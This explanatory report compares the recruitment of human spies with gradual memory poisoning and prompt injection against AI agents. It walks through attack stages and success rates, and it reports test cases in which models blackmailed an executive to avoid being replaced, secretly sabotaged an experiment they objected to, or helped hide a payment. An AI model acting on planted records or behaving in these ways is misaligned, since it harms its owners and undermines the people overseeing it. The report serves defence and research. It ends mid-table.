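# Counterintelligence and the gradual manipulation of AI agents

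## What is gradual manipulation of an AI agent, and why compare it with spying?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks with tools such as email, files or payments. Gradual manipulation, also called slow-burn manipulation, means changing an agent's behaviour through steps or stored records that each look harmless.

In one invented case, a building firm gives an AI agent access to its office inbox, and the agent answers routine mail and keeps notes on its contacts. A stranger starts writing in, posing as a supplier. The stranger asks about delivery dates, corrects a phone number, and thanks the office for a quick reply. After five weeks, the agent's notes list the stranger as an approved contact. When an employee asks the agent to send the new price list to all approved contacts, the stranger gets a copy without having broken into anything. A manager who reread the messages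 one at a time would probably find none worth stopping.

### How an AI agent comes to have a past

The core of the agent is a very large set of numbers, the model's weights, which the developer sets during training. In ordinary use the weights stay fixed, however many emails the agent reads, but the text given to the model changes. In each session, meaning one continuous conversation or task, the model reads its standing instructions, the user's request and whatever its tools bring back. It then produces more text, and the surrounding software turns some of that text into actions, such as sending an email or editing a file. Because instructions and incoming material both reach the model as text, it can wrongly treat words in a document, web page or message as an instruction, a weakness known as prompt injection.

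When the session ends, its text is gone unless the agent has stored some of it. Persistent memory is the information that an agent stores in one session and reads back in later ones. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) describes it as a triple (S, W, R), where S is the store, W is a write function that turns what the agent is reading into a new or changed entry, and R is a retrieval function that selects some of the entries when a request comes in. In the invented case, the harm began at W, weeks before anyone could notice it, and the entry had no effect until R retrieved it. Security researchers use the term "memory poisoning" for planting such an entry, and *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes how a request as ordinary as sending an email can cause the agent to retrieve it.

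A simulation shows how completely an agent depends on such records. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro instructions that described two months of work on a research project, none of which had happened. The session began with a simple prompt and a short log. The model pieced together its supposed past from chat messages in the workspace, including objections that "it" had raised and a manager had overruled, and then acted on those objections. An employee who had dealt with a supplier for two months could check a doctored file against memory, but the agent has only the file, so anyone who can write to it can change what the agent takes to be its past.

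### Spies, insiders and clearances

Counterintelligence is, roughly, the work of catching other people's spies. Baker (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence*, takes the formal definition from Executive Order 12333, the main order governing US intelligence agencies. It covers gathering information and taking action to identify, disrupt or protect against espionage, sabotage and similar activity on behalf of foreign powers. Baker says this work must find people a foreign service has duped as well as those it has recruited. Baker also observes that, for a spy, the best theft is one the victim never discovers.

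An insider is anyone or anything with legitimate access that could be used to harm the organisation that granted it. The term has only recently been applied to things as well as people. In *I'm Sorry Dave*, Martin and Mercer (2025) define a human insider as a person who abuses an organisation's trust by acting in ways that could cause harm, and argue that the definition works equally well for AI if "person" is changed to "entity". Paul Martin used to head the British government's protective security agency, and Sarah Mercer researches AI at the Alan Turing Institute.

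A security clearance is a government's decision, after a background check, that a person may see classified information. Agencies repeat the check at intervals, and in the United States they also run continuous vetting, which automatically monitors records about cleared people.

The building firm's trouble resembles espionage in the order of its steps. Mulligan (2026), in *Espionage in Our AI Future*, lists the work of a case officer, the intelligence officer who finds and directs spies, as spotting, assessing, developing, recruiting and handling. Most of these steps come before the person being recruited has done anything wrong. A security office that looks only for the forbidden act will miss the earlier steps, when the process would have been easy to stop, and so will a filter that inspects an AI agent's messages one at a time.

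### Manipulation, drift and misalignment

An AI agent that has worked well for months may start to harm its owner for different reasons, and writing on "AI insiders" often confuses them. An outsider may have changed what the agent reads or remembers. The agent's behavior may have drifted without any attacker involved. Or the model may be pursuing goals that neither its developer nor its owner intended, which AI researchers call misalignment. This report is about manipulation by outsiders, but it also describes the other two problems because they supply much of the evidence that people cite and because all three can look alike to the owner.

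Drift can come from good intentions. Martin and Mercer mention "prompt-rot", in which well-meaning developers keep adjusting an agent's instructions until it no longer behaves as it did. *Agent Drift* (2026) tries to quantify drift more generally. Across 847 simulated workflows, its measure of behavioural stability fell below the threshold for detectable drift after a median of 73 interactions, and the decline sped up from 0.08 points per 50 interactions at the start to 0.19 between the 300th and the 400th. These figures are projections that depend on the simulation framework's assumptions, not measurements of agents in real workplaces. Because drift can occur without an enemy, a defender cannot infer one from a slow change in behaviour alone.

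The best-known example of misalignment is a June 2025 experiment by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. *Agentic Misalignment* placed models in the role of "Alex", an AI agent overseeing email at a fictional company. In the main version, Alex had instructions to serve American interests. It learned from the company's email that the firm was moving away from that goal, that an executive named Kyle would replace Alex with another system that afternoon, and that Kyle was having an affair. Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers, running each 100 times. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed Kyle in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Llama 4 Maverick never did so with the original prompt, but did in 12% of runs after the researchers changed the prompt slightly.

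The researchers had tried to make blackmail look like the only option. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind, that the rest of the board was out of reach, and that Kyle's likely successors agreed with him. The models showed no such behaviour when they faced neither a threat of replacement nor a conflict of goals. The percentages therefore measure what models did when they seemed to have no alternative, and don't estimate how often an office agent will act against its employer. At the time, Anthropic knew of no case of it in real use.

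By 2026, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had a perfect score on this test, meaning no blackmail at all, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*. The longer technical account, also titled *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), traces the old behaviour mainly to a gap in training. Nearly all the safety training for Claude 4 had consisted of chat without tools, and in an unfamiliar role the model fell back on patterns from text it had been trained on earlier, which included a good deal of science fiction about machines that resist shutdown. Training on thousands of examples of restraint in very similar scenarios lowered the misalignment rate only from 22% to 15%. Examples that also included reasoning about ethics and values lowered it to about 3%.

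However, a good score on a familiar test can be misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was near zero after training on scenarios built like the test, but it still misbehaved much more often than later models in situations far from its training. Anthropic concedes that its auditing cannot yet rule out catastrophic autonomous action. Lynch and colleagues also found a new failure in the Gemini simulation described above, where the model secretly altered the experiment it objected to in 11 of 20 runs. Ten of the eleven other models they tested never did so secretly in 200 runs. The researchers had tuned the scenario partly against Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the gap between models is less informative than the fact that the behaviour recurs.

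There are now real cases too. Lynch and colleagues point to an agent that published a personal attack on a volunteer software maintainer who had rejected its code. Anthropic has also examined incidents in which Claude models took offensive actions against real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models stayed focused on solving the exercises and did not try to hide what they had done.

Alex's motive, if it has one, comes from its instructions and situation, not from a stranger who sends it friendly messages over five weeks. Anthropic's companion scenario is closer to recruitment, because a competitor asks the agent outright for confidential defence blueprints. But the competitor asks only once, and the agent is already at odds with its employer.

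Lynch and colleagues treat harmful compliance as a separate category, in which the model does what a user wants and the request itself is bad. In one of their transcripts, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 helps the founder of a failing company send investors a doubtful figure, then drafts a reply that leaves out a payment to the founder, then edits the payment out of a spreadsheet. It refuses only when the founder asks it to rewrite board minutes. This step-by-step escalation is familiar from accounts of spying, but the founder is the agent's own user and is entitled to give it instructions. An outside manipulator has to gain that authority first.

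The distinction also affects how to fix an agent. Better training made the Claude models stop blackmailing fictional executives, but it would not remove the stranger's name from the building firm's contact notes. Deleting the notes would fix the building firm's agent but not a misaligned model.

Security writers disagree about which insiders are most dangerous. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "agentic insider threat" for misalignment that arises in training and needs no outside adversary. It calls the human parallel "precise" because, it argues, the most dangerous human insiders are people who have sincerely absorbed a slightly wrong version of the organisation's goals. Martin and Mercer argue that the insiders who can do the most harm are those whom a capable outside actor, such as a hostile state, recruits and directs. Neither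 work includes a count of cases that would settle the question. If Martin and Mercer are right, research on AI insiders has concentrated on the less dangerous kind.

### Who compares AI agents with human insiders

Martin and Mercer made the case early, first in *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a January 2025 commentary for RUSI, a British defence institute, and later at greater length. They complain that personnel security specialists mostly do not think about AI, and AI experts mostly do not think about insiders. To give both groups a common language, they propose a taxonomy with five main variables, drawn from known human cases. Here is the taxonomy applied to the building firm's agent.

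| Variable | What it asks about a human insider | The building firm's AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Intentionality | Does the person knowingly do something illicit? | No sign of it: the agent followed its notes |
| External influence | Does someone outside manipulate, direct or coerce the person? | Yes, the stranger, through ordinary mail |
| Covertness | How well does the person conceal the harmful acts? | The stranger conceals a purpose; the agent conceals nothing |
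| Timing | Did the propensity to do harm develop before or after joining? | After deployment |
| Access | How much harm can the person do with legitimate access alone? | Whatever the inbox, the contacts and the price list allow |

The agent differs from a human spy in the covertness row. Martin and Mercer note that their variables overlap, since covertness implies some deception and deception implies some intention. This holds for a recruited spy, because the person who takes the documents also lies about it. In the building firm, the insider is the agent and someone else does the deceiving. The agent would show its notes to anyone who asked. Investigators would find no guilty behaviour in the agent, but they might find the problem in an afternoon by checking its notes for entries that no employee had authorised.

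Martin and Mercer give AI only one sentence under the heading of external influence, where they say that outsiders could manipulate or direct it too. Their example of outside interference, elsewhere in the paper, is a single blunt command inserted into a prompt, which is very different from five weeks of polite correspondence.

*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), a policy memorandum from Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, makes the boldest claim, that the potential insider risk from AI models is "functionally indistinguishable" from the human one. Under official US definitions, an insider may do harm "wittingly or unwittingly". If intent is optional, the memorandum argues, the remaining elements are authorised access and an action that damages national security. AI models increasingly have the access. They run on classified military networks,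 and the US military's GenAI.mil platform has passed 1.3 million users. To show that models can take damaging actions, the memorandum cites experiments in which they sabotaged work, leaked information or lied to their overseers, though it grants that behaviour in adversarial tests may not carry over to deployment. Most existing insider rules refer to "a person" or "personnel", so they may not cover AI models. Pistillo and colleagues want the government to adapt its existing practices for cleared staff, including common guidelines for judging them and continuous vetting.

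This is hard to fault as a statement about consequences, because a leaked file does the same damage whoever leaked it. But the memorandum moves quickly from equal harm to similar countermeasures, and that step needs its own argument. Debt checks on cleared staff work, where they work at all, because debt can push a person towards selling secrets, and an AI agent with the same access has no debts. The memorandum is also about misaligned models, and it leaves open how well its proposals would catch an agent that an outsider has misled.

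Graves (2026), in *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial*, starts from that difference in motive. In intelligence work, human spies are traditionally said to act out of money, ideology, coercion or ego, and Graves, who teaches intelligence studies at The Citadel, a US military college, says that models do not. But once an organisation gives a model tasks, access and some discretion, the model is in the same position as a human insider, and the organisation has to judge its trustworthiness without a clear view of what goes on inside it. Graves worries most about models that summarise and rank secret reporting before any analyst reads it, and compares them with Kim Philby, the Soviet spy inside British intelligence who helped shape what his own service believed about Moscow. Graves also uses the cases of Robert Hanssen and Aldrich Ames, long-serving spies in the FBI and the CIA,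 to warn that an insider who understands the checks can influence what they detect.

Graves also notes that defenders have an advantage with AI, because they can inspect a model directly, which no agency can do with an officer's mind. They can pause the model, copy it, probe its weights and rerun its behaviour at scale.

Gradual manipulation does not fit neatly into Graves's categories. Graves treats a model exposed through a software vulnerability as a matter for cybersecurity, but the building firm's agent had no vulnerability in the usual sense, since taking notes on correspondents was its job. The firm still faced Graves's central question, which is whether an organisation can keep relying on something that has access to its secrets, that it cannot easily see into, and that hostile outsiders are trying to exploit.

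Microsoft's chief executive, Nadella (2026), has since taken up the idea. *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* recommends treating models as insider risks because any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or be compromised, even without malice. Nadella makes the most limited use of the analogy, borrowing the precautions organisations take around powerful staff without making any claim about a model's inner life. ASIS International's *The Authority Gap*, written for security professionals, takes the analogy much further by treating AI agents as high-clearance assets open to "defection or recruitment". Recruitment normally ends with somebody agreeing to something, but the building firm's agent agreed to nothing, so an investigator would find no moment when it became disloyal.

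Martin and Mercer saw this danger. They recall that biologists learned over a century ago to be wary of anthropomorphism, the habit of ascribing human traits to other species, and they note that a language model may appear to deceive without intending to. They still think the right kind of anthropomorphism can suggest hypotheses, provided one remembers that similar behaviour may have very different causes.

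Martin and Mercer also say that personnel security relies heavily on custom, much of it with little empirical support, and that practitioners still struggle to find signs that reliably predict which employees will turn against their employer. They call the evidence base for both human and AI insiders "flimsy". A vetting practice may therefore have been widely used for decades without anyone showing that it catches spies, so its age is no reason to expect it to catch a manipulated AI agent. But it is far easier to test the practice on AI agents, because automated tests of a language model run quickly and in large numbers, while researchers who study human spies have only the few who were caught.

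## How are people drawn into spying?

Intelligence services have taught recruitment for decades, and some of what they teach is public. Burkett, in *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment* (2013), describes how American case officers learn to find spies and argues that they should learn it differently. (In intelligence work, "agent" traditionally means a recruited spy.) Burkett writes for recruiters, so the article is candid about method but has little on how often the method works. The best public source on that question is a database of Americans known to have spied against their own country, kept by a US Defense Department research centre since the 1980s. Herbig (2017), in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, analyses the 209 people in it.

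### The six steps and their traces

The recruitment cycle starts with spotting, when a case officer identifies someone who could supply what the service wants. In the assessing step, the officer checks whether the person has access to it and begins to work out their motives and weak points. In the developing step, the officer builds a relationship with the person to continue the assessment and see how they respond to small requests. In the recruiting step, the person agrees to work for the service. Handling covers training, meetings, tasks and debriefings, often for years. In the last step, the officer passes the spy to a colleague or ends the relationship.

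Spotting leaves very little evidence for a defender to find. *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001* (Herbig and Wiskoff, 2002), an earlier study from the same database, reports that when a Soviet intelligence officer stopped Nelson Drummond, a US Navy clerk, on a London street in 1958, the officer already knew that Drummond was in debt. Occasionally spotting leaves a public trace. Chinese intelligence was behind an English-language advertisement for people to write "political papers", which Glenn Shriver, an American graduate looking for work in China, answered in 2004.

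To assess and develop a potential spy, a case officer needs contact with them, which colleagues or an employer may hear about. People with US clearances have to disclose their contacts with foreign nationals, but this relies on the person being cultivated to report the contact. Benjamin Bishop, a defence contractor in Hawaii who was having an affair with a Chinese graduate student, put a masculine version of her name on his forms. The case officer may also offer gifts, paid trips and small, unusual writing jobs at this stage.

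The pitch is a private conversation and can be short. After a friend had quietly assessed him, Clyde Conrad, an American sergeant in West Germany, agreed over lunch to work for Hungarian military intelligence. He was soon stealing documents from his headquarters. A refusal can help a defender more, because the person can report the approach. The OSS, the CIA's wartime predecessor, told its recruiters to use half-suggestions and leave themselves a way out.

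Handling leaves the most evidence, since spies have to take documents out of the building and tend to spend the money they receive. Co-workers of Michael Allen, a Navy clerk in the Philippines, noticed his constant photocopying, his free spending and his boasts about foreign contacts. In each of the three periods Herbig compares, surveillance and tips accounted for roughly three-fifths of the detections whose method is known. By this step, though, the spy is usually already passing secrets.

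A spy may resume contact with a foreign intelligence service even after going to prison. Jim Nicholson, a CIA officer, went to prison in 1997 for spying for Russia. In 2006 he began training his son to contact the Russians on his behalf. They paid the son $47,000 and asked how Nicholson thought the Americans had caught him. The FBI followed the son on his travels and photocopied his notebook.

So the evidence improves as the harm grows, and the one person with a reason to keep quiet has much of the early evidence. The building firm whose AI agent came to trust a friendly stranger is better placed, because all the stranger's messages are still in the firm's inbox unless someone has deleted them.

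### From four motives to six principles

Burkett writes that CIA case officers usually say people spy because of money, ideology, compromise and ego, or MICE. Pyotr Popov, a Soviet military intelligence officer, sold secrets in Vienna from 1953 to support a wife and a mistress. Ana Montes, an analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency, spied for Cuba for more than 16 years out of belief, and her only salary was from her government job. Compromise means blackmail or other coercion, which CIA training discourages because coerced people are resentful and do only enough to avoid punishment. Ego includes the wish for revenge, as with a military officer passed over for promotion.

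Burkett thinks this list is no longer useful. It may explain how someone starts spying, but it is less good at explaining why they continue for decades. It can also mislead case officers. An officer who believes a spy works for money will try to use money to control them, and a spy who cares about the cause will then feel like hired help. Christopher Felix, an operations officer after the Second World War, saw American case officers cut off funds to enforce discipline and often get highly unreliable information as a result.

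Burkett proposes replacing MICE with six principles of influence from the psychologist Robert Cialdini, who studied how salespeople, fundraisers and con artists get people to agree to things.

- Reciprocation is the feeling that one ought to repay what another person has given. A case officer might help with a visa or a minor problem, which also gives the two a reason to meet again.
- Authority is the habit of complying with people who seem to have standing. Most cover stories make the case officer an official or a successful businessperson.
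- Scarcity makes an offer more attractive because it may soon disappear. A case officer can present spying as a brief chance to act on beliefs the person has already voiced.
- Commitment and consistency is the wish to act in line with what one has already said or done.
- Liking is the tendency to go along with people we feel close to. Popov saw in his case officer, George Kisevalter, a strong likeness to an older brother who had been against the Soviet government.
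- Social proof is the use of other people's behaviour as a guide to what is correct. A case officer might mention that other "partners" have brought documents out in a certain way.

A concession can create a sense of obligation, just as a gift can. Cialdini describes a Boy Scout who tried to sell him a five-dollar circus ticket and, when he hesitated, offered him one-dollar chocolate bars instead. Cialdini bought two, though he says he doesn't like chocolate. In experiments, people agreed to a small request more readily if they had first heard a larger one, and they were then more open to later requests.

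MICE lists the motives of the person being recruited, while Cialdini's principles describe what the recruiter does to that person. A credit check may reveal debts, but it won't reveal a string of small favours from a new friend. A defender who accepts Burkett's argument therefore has to watch people's relationships as well as their circumstances.

Burkett says the new framework is more effective and rests on decades of experiments, but the experiments the article describes concern everyday requests, and its evidence about espionage consists of famous cases reinterpreted afterwards. Burkett doesn't compare case officers trained on one list with those trained on the other. Herbig, discussing the article, sensibly cautions that a favour reliably produces some favour in return, not treason. Both lists can also be right about the same person, as Popov needed the money and was fond of Kisevalter.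 Testing Cialdini's principles on language models is much easier, and researchers have since done so.

### The telephone directory

Of the six principles, commitment and consistency matters most for gradual manipulation. Burkett's example is the "classic" first request for an internal telephone directory. The directory is not public, but handing it over seems to hurt nobody. Once the target has done so, the case officer can describe it as sharing information for the good of both countries, and can describe the next, more sensitive document the same way. The target would then have to explain why this document is different, or admit that handing over the first one was a mistake, in order to refuse. Burkett notes that this need not involve blackmail. The sequence can begin before any document is requested, when the two agree that their countries need informal channels to understand each other.

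Burkett also cites research on American airmen whom China and North Korea held during the Korean War. Their captors got some of them to say on film that they had dropped germ bombs. According to Burkett, the captors did this without threats or torture, by having prisoners concede that life in the United States was not perfect, then write the concession down, expand it and defend it. Some came to believe, at least for a time, that they had committed war crimes. Because these men were prisoners, their case is weak evidence about people who are free to break off contact.

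The businessman Tai Shen Kuo recruited two men for China whose cases are more typical. As Herbig recounts, Kuo met James Fondren, a retired Air Force officer with a struggling consulting business, at a country club in Louisiana. Kuo proposed that Fondren write opinion papers for a friend in Hong Kong, and Fondren received between $800 and $1,500 for each. He also took a trip to China that included golf. In 2001 Fondren went back to work for the government and regained his Top Secret clearance, and some of his later papers drew on classified reports. He wrote 30 papers over 11 years, and his business never had another client.

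Kuo's other source, Gregg Bergersen, was a weapons analyst at the Pentagon who hoped for a lucrative job after retirement. Kuo offered the prospect of a partnership, took him to restaurants and paid for trips to Las Vegas. He first asked for open reports from Bergersen's office, and later for restricted and classified ones. Kuo also told Bergersen that the material was going to Taiwan, which was friendlier to the United States than China was, and Bergersen believed him.

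Yet Bergersen understood roughly what he was doing. A hidden FBI camera recorded him telling Kuo that he would go to jail if anyone found out about a report he was sharing. Shriver, too, eventually asked his generous Chinese friends what they wanted, and they told him they wanted secrets. He then took $70,000 from them while applying for jobs at the State Department and the CIA. At his sentencing, Shriver said that by the time he realised his situation it was too late, which is hard to reconcile with his having asked that question. In both cases the small steps made it easier to continue but did not hide what the men were doing, whereas the building firm's AI agent at no point identified its actions as wrong.

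### Aldrich Ames and Victor Cherkashin

In 1985, Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer facing bankruptcy, walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington planning to make just one sale. For $50,000, he would hand over information about some CIA sources whom the agency suspected of being double agents.

Victor Cherkashin, the KGB's counterintelligence chief at the embassy, took the information and paid for it. In Cherkashin's account, which Burkett quotes at length, he first told Ames that the KGB's only concern was Ames's safety and that it would follow any rules Ames set. He made no threats and did not yet ask for more secrets. He then said that the CIA had sources inside the KGB who might learn about Ames and report him, and asked how the KGB could protect Ames without knowing who they were.

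Ames took out a notepad, wrote down a list of names, tore off the page and handed it over. The list covered almost every CIA source in the Soviet Union. According to Cherkashin, Ames did not say whether the KGB should arrest the people on it. He asked only that those people not find out about him.

The CIA's sources in Moscow were no danger to Ames before his first sale, but afterward any of them might expose him. The sale he had planned as a way out of trouble had given him a strong reason to betray many more people. Cherkashin only had to point this out, and he could do so while sounding concerned for Ames. Burkett writes that one sign of a case officer's influence is whether a spy still tries to limit what he will report. Ames had arrived with a limit, and he gave it up to Cherkashin, who had just promised to respect his rules.

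Burkett sees the principle of liking in Cherkashin's flattery, authority and reciprocation in the offer of a partnership, and commitment in the steady payments that followed. Finding so many principles in one relationship suggests that they are easy to find once one looks for them. Fear of exposure explains the list of names more simply, and it is close to "compromise" in the old list. Cherkashin's memoir is also questionable evidence, because it appeared twenty years after the events and he had good reason to present the episode as a triumph of skill. The account is better evidence of how a first act can create the motive for a second than of which psychological principle was at work.

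### What the known cases add

Ames was typical in that he offered his services without anyone having to spot, assess or develop him first. Herbig groups the 209 Americans into three periods by when they began to spy. The last column here combines all three.

| | 1947–1979 | 1980–1989 | 1990–2015 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 68 | 74 | 67 | 209 |
| Volunteered | 34 | 47 | 39 | 120 |
| Recruited by a foreign intelligence service | 26 | 15 | 16 | 57 |
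| Recruited by family or friends | 7 | 12 | 11 | 30 |
| Intercepted before passing anything | 6 | 29 | 19 | 54 |
| Spied for five years or more | 25 | 19 | 12 | 56 |
| Money the only or main motive | 30 | 47 | 25 | 102 |
| Divided loyalties the only or main motive | 15 | 13 | 24 | 52 |
| No clearance when spying began | 12 | 21 | 29 | 62 |

Of the 209 people, 207 have a known route into spying: 58% of these volunteered and 42% were recruited. Foreign intelligence services recruited only 57 people, a little over a quarter of the total, and some of those recruitments were quick. Drummond's Soviet contact offered him £250 at what seems to have been their first meeting. Herbig does not count how many people a case officer led along step by step, but they can hardly be more than a minority, so it would be a mistake to treat slow recruitment as the normal way trusted people turn. But "volunteer"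 describes only how someone started. Ames counts as a volunteer, and Cherkashin still drew him much further than he had meant to go.

About a quarter of the 209 people never managed to pass anything. Another 38 spied for less than a year, 61 for between one and five years, and 56 for longer. The share who spied for five years or more fell from 37% in the first period to 18% in the last, which Herbig calls heartening. That decline may be overstated, because a study that stops in 2015 can't include anyone who began in 2005 and went undetected until 2020.

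Money was the only or main motive for about half of the 209 people, and commitment to another country or cause was for a quarter. Since 1990 the two motives have been almost equally common. Resentment at work came third, with 27 people, followed by the wish to please someone, with 19. Coercion was the main motive for only five people, which fits the CIA's low opinion of blackmail, and all five began spying before 1980. More than half of the 209 had several motives, and even a motive that looks simple may be more complicated. Ames later told an interviewer that he had wanted the money because it meant he was not a failure.

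When they began to spy, 138 of the 209 held a security clearance, 62 did not, and the status of nine is unknown. About a third of those without a clearance relied on an accomplice who had access. Most of the group had already passed a government background check. Herbig and Wiskoff conclude that, with a few exceptions, people do not apply for a clearance intending to spy but decide to do so later, as their needs and opportunities change. Edward Buchanan, one of the exceptions, offered secrets to the East Germans and the Soviets in 1985, while he was still an Air Force student waiting for his clearance.

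Recruits seem more dangerous than volunteers in that they are less often caught early. In the 150 cases that Herbig and Wiskoff studied, the authorities intercepted 38% of volunteers before they could pass anything, but only one of the 32 people whom a foreign service had recruited. Recruiters choose well-placed people and train them, while many volunteers were young servicemen who telephoned or walked into an embassy that the FBI was watching. This partly supports Martin and Mercer's view that the worst insiders are those whom a capable outsider recruits and directs. But Ames, Robert Hanssen and John Walker all volunteered, and they did enormous damage.

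The same difference may also skew the headline figures. If volunteers are easier to catch, a list of people who were caught will contain too many of them, and the true share of recruits is probably higher than 42%, though nobody knows by how much. The list also omits cases that are still classified and cases that prosecutors chose not to bring. Herbig (2008), in *Changes in Espionage by Americans*, warned that changes in the numbers over the years may reflect prosecution policy more than espionage. Information about motives comes largely from press reports, court papers and what offenders said about themselves after their arrest. Everyone on the list is an American who acted against the United States, whereas Burkett's advice concerns foreigners whom the CIA wants to recruit.

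The database's most serious gap for studying gradual recruitment is that it omits the people on whom the method failed. It has no entry for someone who refused a pitch, or who handed over a telephone directory and then broke off contact. It also has no comparison group of cleared employees who had the same debts and grievances but never spied. Without those people, researchers can describe how some spies were drawn in, but not how often the method works or which targets will give in.

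## How is an agent's memory turned against its owner?

Researchers who attack AI agents can run the same attack hundreds of times and record where each attempt failed, so unlike people who study espionage, they can count the failures.

For an attack through persistent memory to work, the agent must write a false record, retrieve it in a later session, and act on it, as the building firm's agent did. Retrieval alone is not enough, because an agent can ignore what it retrieves.

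### The arithmetic of a planted record

Let *w* be the probability that the agent writes the false record, *r* the probability that it retrieves the record in a later session once it is there, and *u* the probability that it acts on the record once retrieved. The chance that the attack works in one later session is the product:

P = w × r × u

If *w* is 0.9, *r* is 0.7 and *u* is 0.6, then P = 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6 ≈ 0.38, so the attack fails more often than not even though each stage usually succeeds. Halving any one of the three values halves P, so a defender can choose which stage to target.

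Memory, however, gives the attacker repeated tries. The agent writes the record once, and each later session is another chance to retrieve it and act on it. Suppose that chance is only 5% per session and the sessions are independent. The probability that nothing happens in 30 sessions is 0.95³⁰, or about 0.21, so the probability of at least one harmful act is about 79%. For *n* sessions, and counting the chance that the agent never wrote the record at all, the formula is:

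Pₙ = w × [1 − (1 − r × u)ⁿ]

As *n* grows, this approaches *w*. If a record stays in memory permanently, the retrieval and use stages can only delay the harm, and whether it occurs depends only on the write stage.

The formula needs values of *r* and *u* measured on records that passed the earlier stages, because the stages interfere with one another. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (Zang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four published attacks against four memory systems. Adjusting the false text to make retrieval more likely lowered the write rate from 59.4% to 47.3%. Text placed directly in the memory store came up in 93.1% of relevant searches, but in only 77.9% after the memory software rewrote it. Multiplying rates from separate tests can therefore make an attack look stronger than it is.

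### One document, one false record

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik et al., 2026) measured all three stages on six models. The attacker controls one document that a user asks an assistant to read, but cannot see or edit the assistant's memory and takes no part in the later session. Each of the 700 test cases pairs an attacker's goal with a document based on a news article, legal filing, computer code or other source. In 500 cases, the goal was to change what the assistant says, for instance by making it store an invented brand preference or health condition. In the other 200, it was to change what an agent does with its tools, such as where it sends files.

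An automated search then looked for a form of hidden text that would work in many documents. With the resulting text, GPT-5.5 wrote the false preference or belief in 99.8% of cases, compared with 4.2% for a simpler attack from earlier research.

| Model | Wrote a false preference or belief | Wrote a false instruction about actions | Whole attack worked, preferences and beliefs | Whole attack worked, actions |
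|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 41.0% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 58.0% | 65.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 52.0% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 73.9% | 60.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 69.0% | 66.0% |

The write rates come from tests in which the model controlled its own memory. The figures for the whole attack come from later tasks related to the planted subject, in which a separate program chose which records to retrieve. For GPT-5.4 and actions, for example, the rates for the three stages were 81.0%, 90.1% and 86.3%, which multiply to 63%.

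The paper's abstract also gives a figure of 60–89%. According to the results tables, this is how often an agent carried out or attempted the planted action once the record had been retrieved, on a task about a related subject. It doesn't measure how often the record was written or retrieved, although the introduction calls it a retrieval rate. To get enough cases for every model, the researchers put the records into memory themselves, including some that the model under test had refused to save. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 60% on this measure, but the whole attack worked on it in only 3% of cases because it so rarely wrote the record.

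The subject of the later task mattered most. On unrelated tasks, the whole attack worked at most 1% of the time for preferences and beliefs and 5% for actions. GPT-5.5 wrote 79 of the 100 action records that the researchers had paired with related tasks, and acted on 65 of them. In the unrelated group, it wrote 85 and acted on two. At those rates, an agent with a planted record would have roughly a 5% chance of misbehaving per session if one task in thirty touched the planted subject. An attacker who knows the owner's business can raise that chance by choosing a subject that is likely to come up, such as a building firm sending a price list to its contacts.

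Pulipaka and colleagues attribute the pattern to how closely a record resembles information the agent ought to use. An agent that remembers a customer's allergy should take it into account, and a false allergy has the same form. The type of goal matters too. Instructions to leak data were among the hardest to get into memory, but once stored, they were the ones every model followed most often. Apart from Sonnet 4.6, the models seldom refused once a record was in memory, so most of the resistance came when the record was being written.

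Agents also sometimes resist an attack without telling the owner about it. In 61% of the action cases where Sonnet 4.6 wrote nothing, it openly refused, typically telling the user that the document contained a suspicious instruction. GPT-5.5 did this in 2% of such cases and otherwise just answered the user's question. In one transcript, it identified the injected text in its reasoning but didn't mention it in its reply. Similarly, when an employee turns down a foreign intelligence service but never reports the approach, the attempt fails but nobody warns the next target.

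The risk depends on the surrounding software as well as the model. GPT-5.5 wrote far fewer false records when the researchers gave it documents and memory tools in the formats Claude and Gemini use. Its rates also fell, to 75.0% for preferences and beliefs and 46.5% for actions, when a separate program decided what to store. That program saw only the user's question and the model's reply, so the false claim had to appear in the reply before it could be stored.

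The researchers also tried 25 attacks by hand on each of three live services. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false record in 24 cases, and Kimi did in 22. Because the researchers had picked attacks that already worked in the laboratory, these results confirm that the weakness exists in real products but are a poor guide to how often an attacker would succeed.

### How the record gets in

Hiding an instruction in a document is only one way to tamper with an agent's memory. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* describes four ways an agent writes to its long-term memory. In an explicit write, the agent follows an instruction in the text it reads to store something. Other agents have a standing rule, such as "save relevant information", and apply it to everything they read. The third way is compaction, in which the software condenses a long history into a summary when the session ends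 or the text outgrows the available space. Finally, some agents turn a completed task into a reusable procedure, often called a skill, and follow it the next time they get a similar task.

Each channel has weak points, and the paper lists nine. Some lie in the model, which cannot reliably tell where a sentence came from once many sources share the same context. Others lie in vague instructions about what to keep, or in software that stores whatever the model selects without a further check. The paper derives six classes of attack from these weak points and tests them on two agent systems, OpenClaw and HERMES, in a benchmark of 3,240 cases. In the table, "acted on" means the share of written records that affected the agent's behaviour in a later session, so it combines retrieval and use.

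| Attack class | How it works | OpenClaw: written | OpenClaw: acted on | HERMES: written | HERMES: acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
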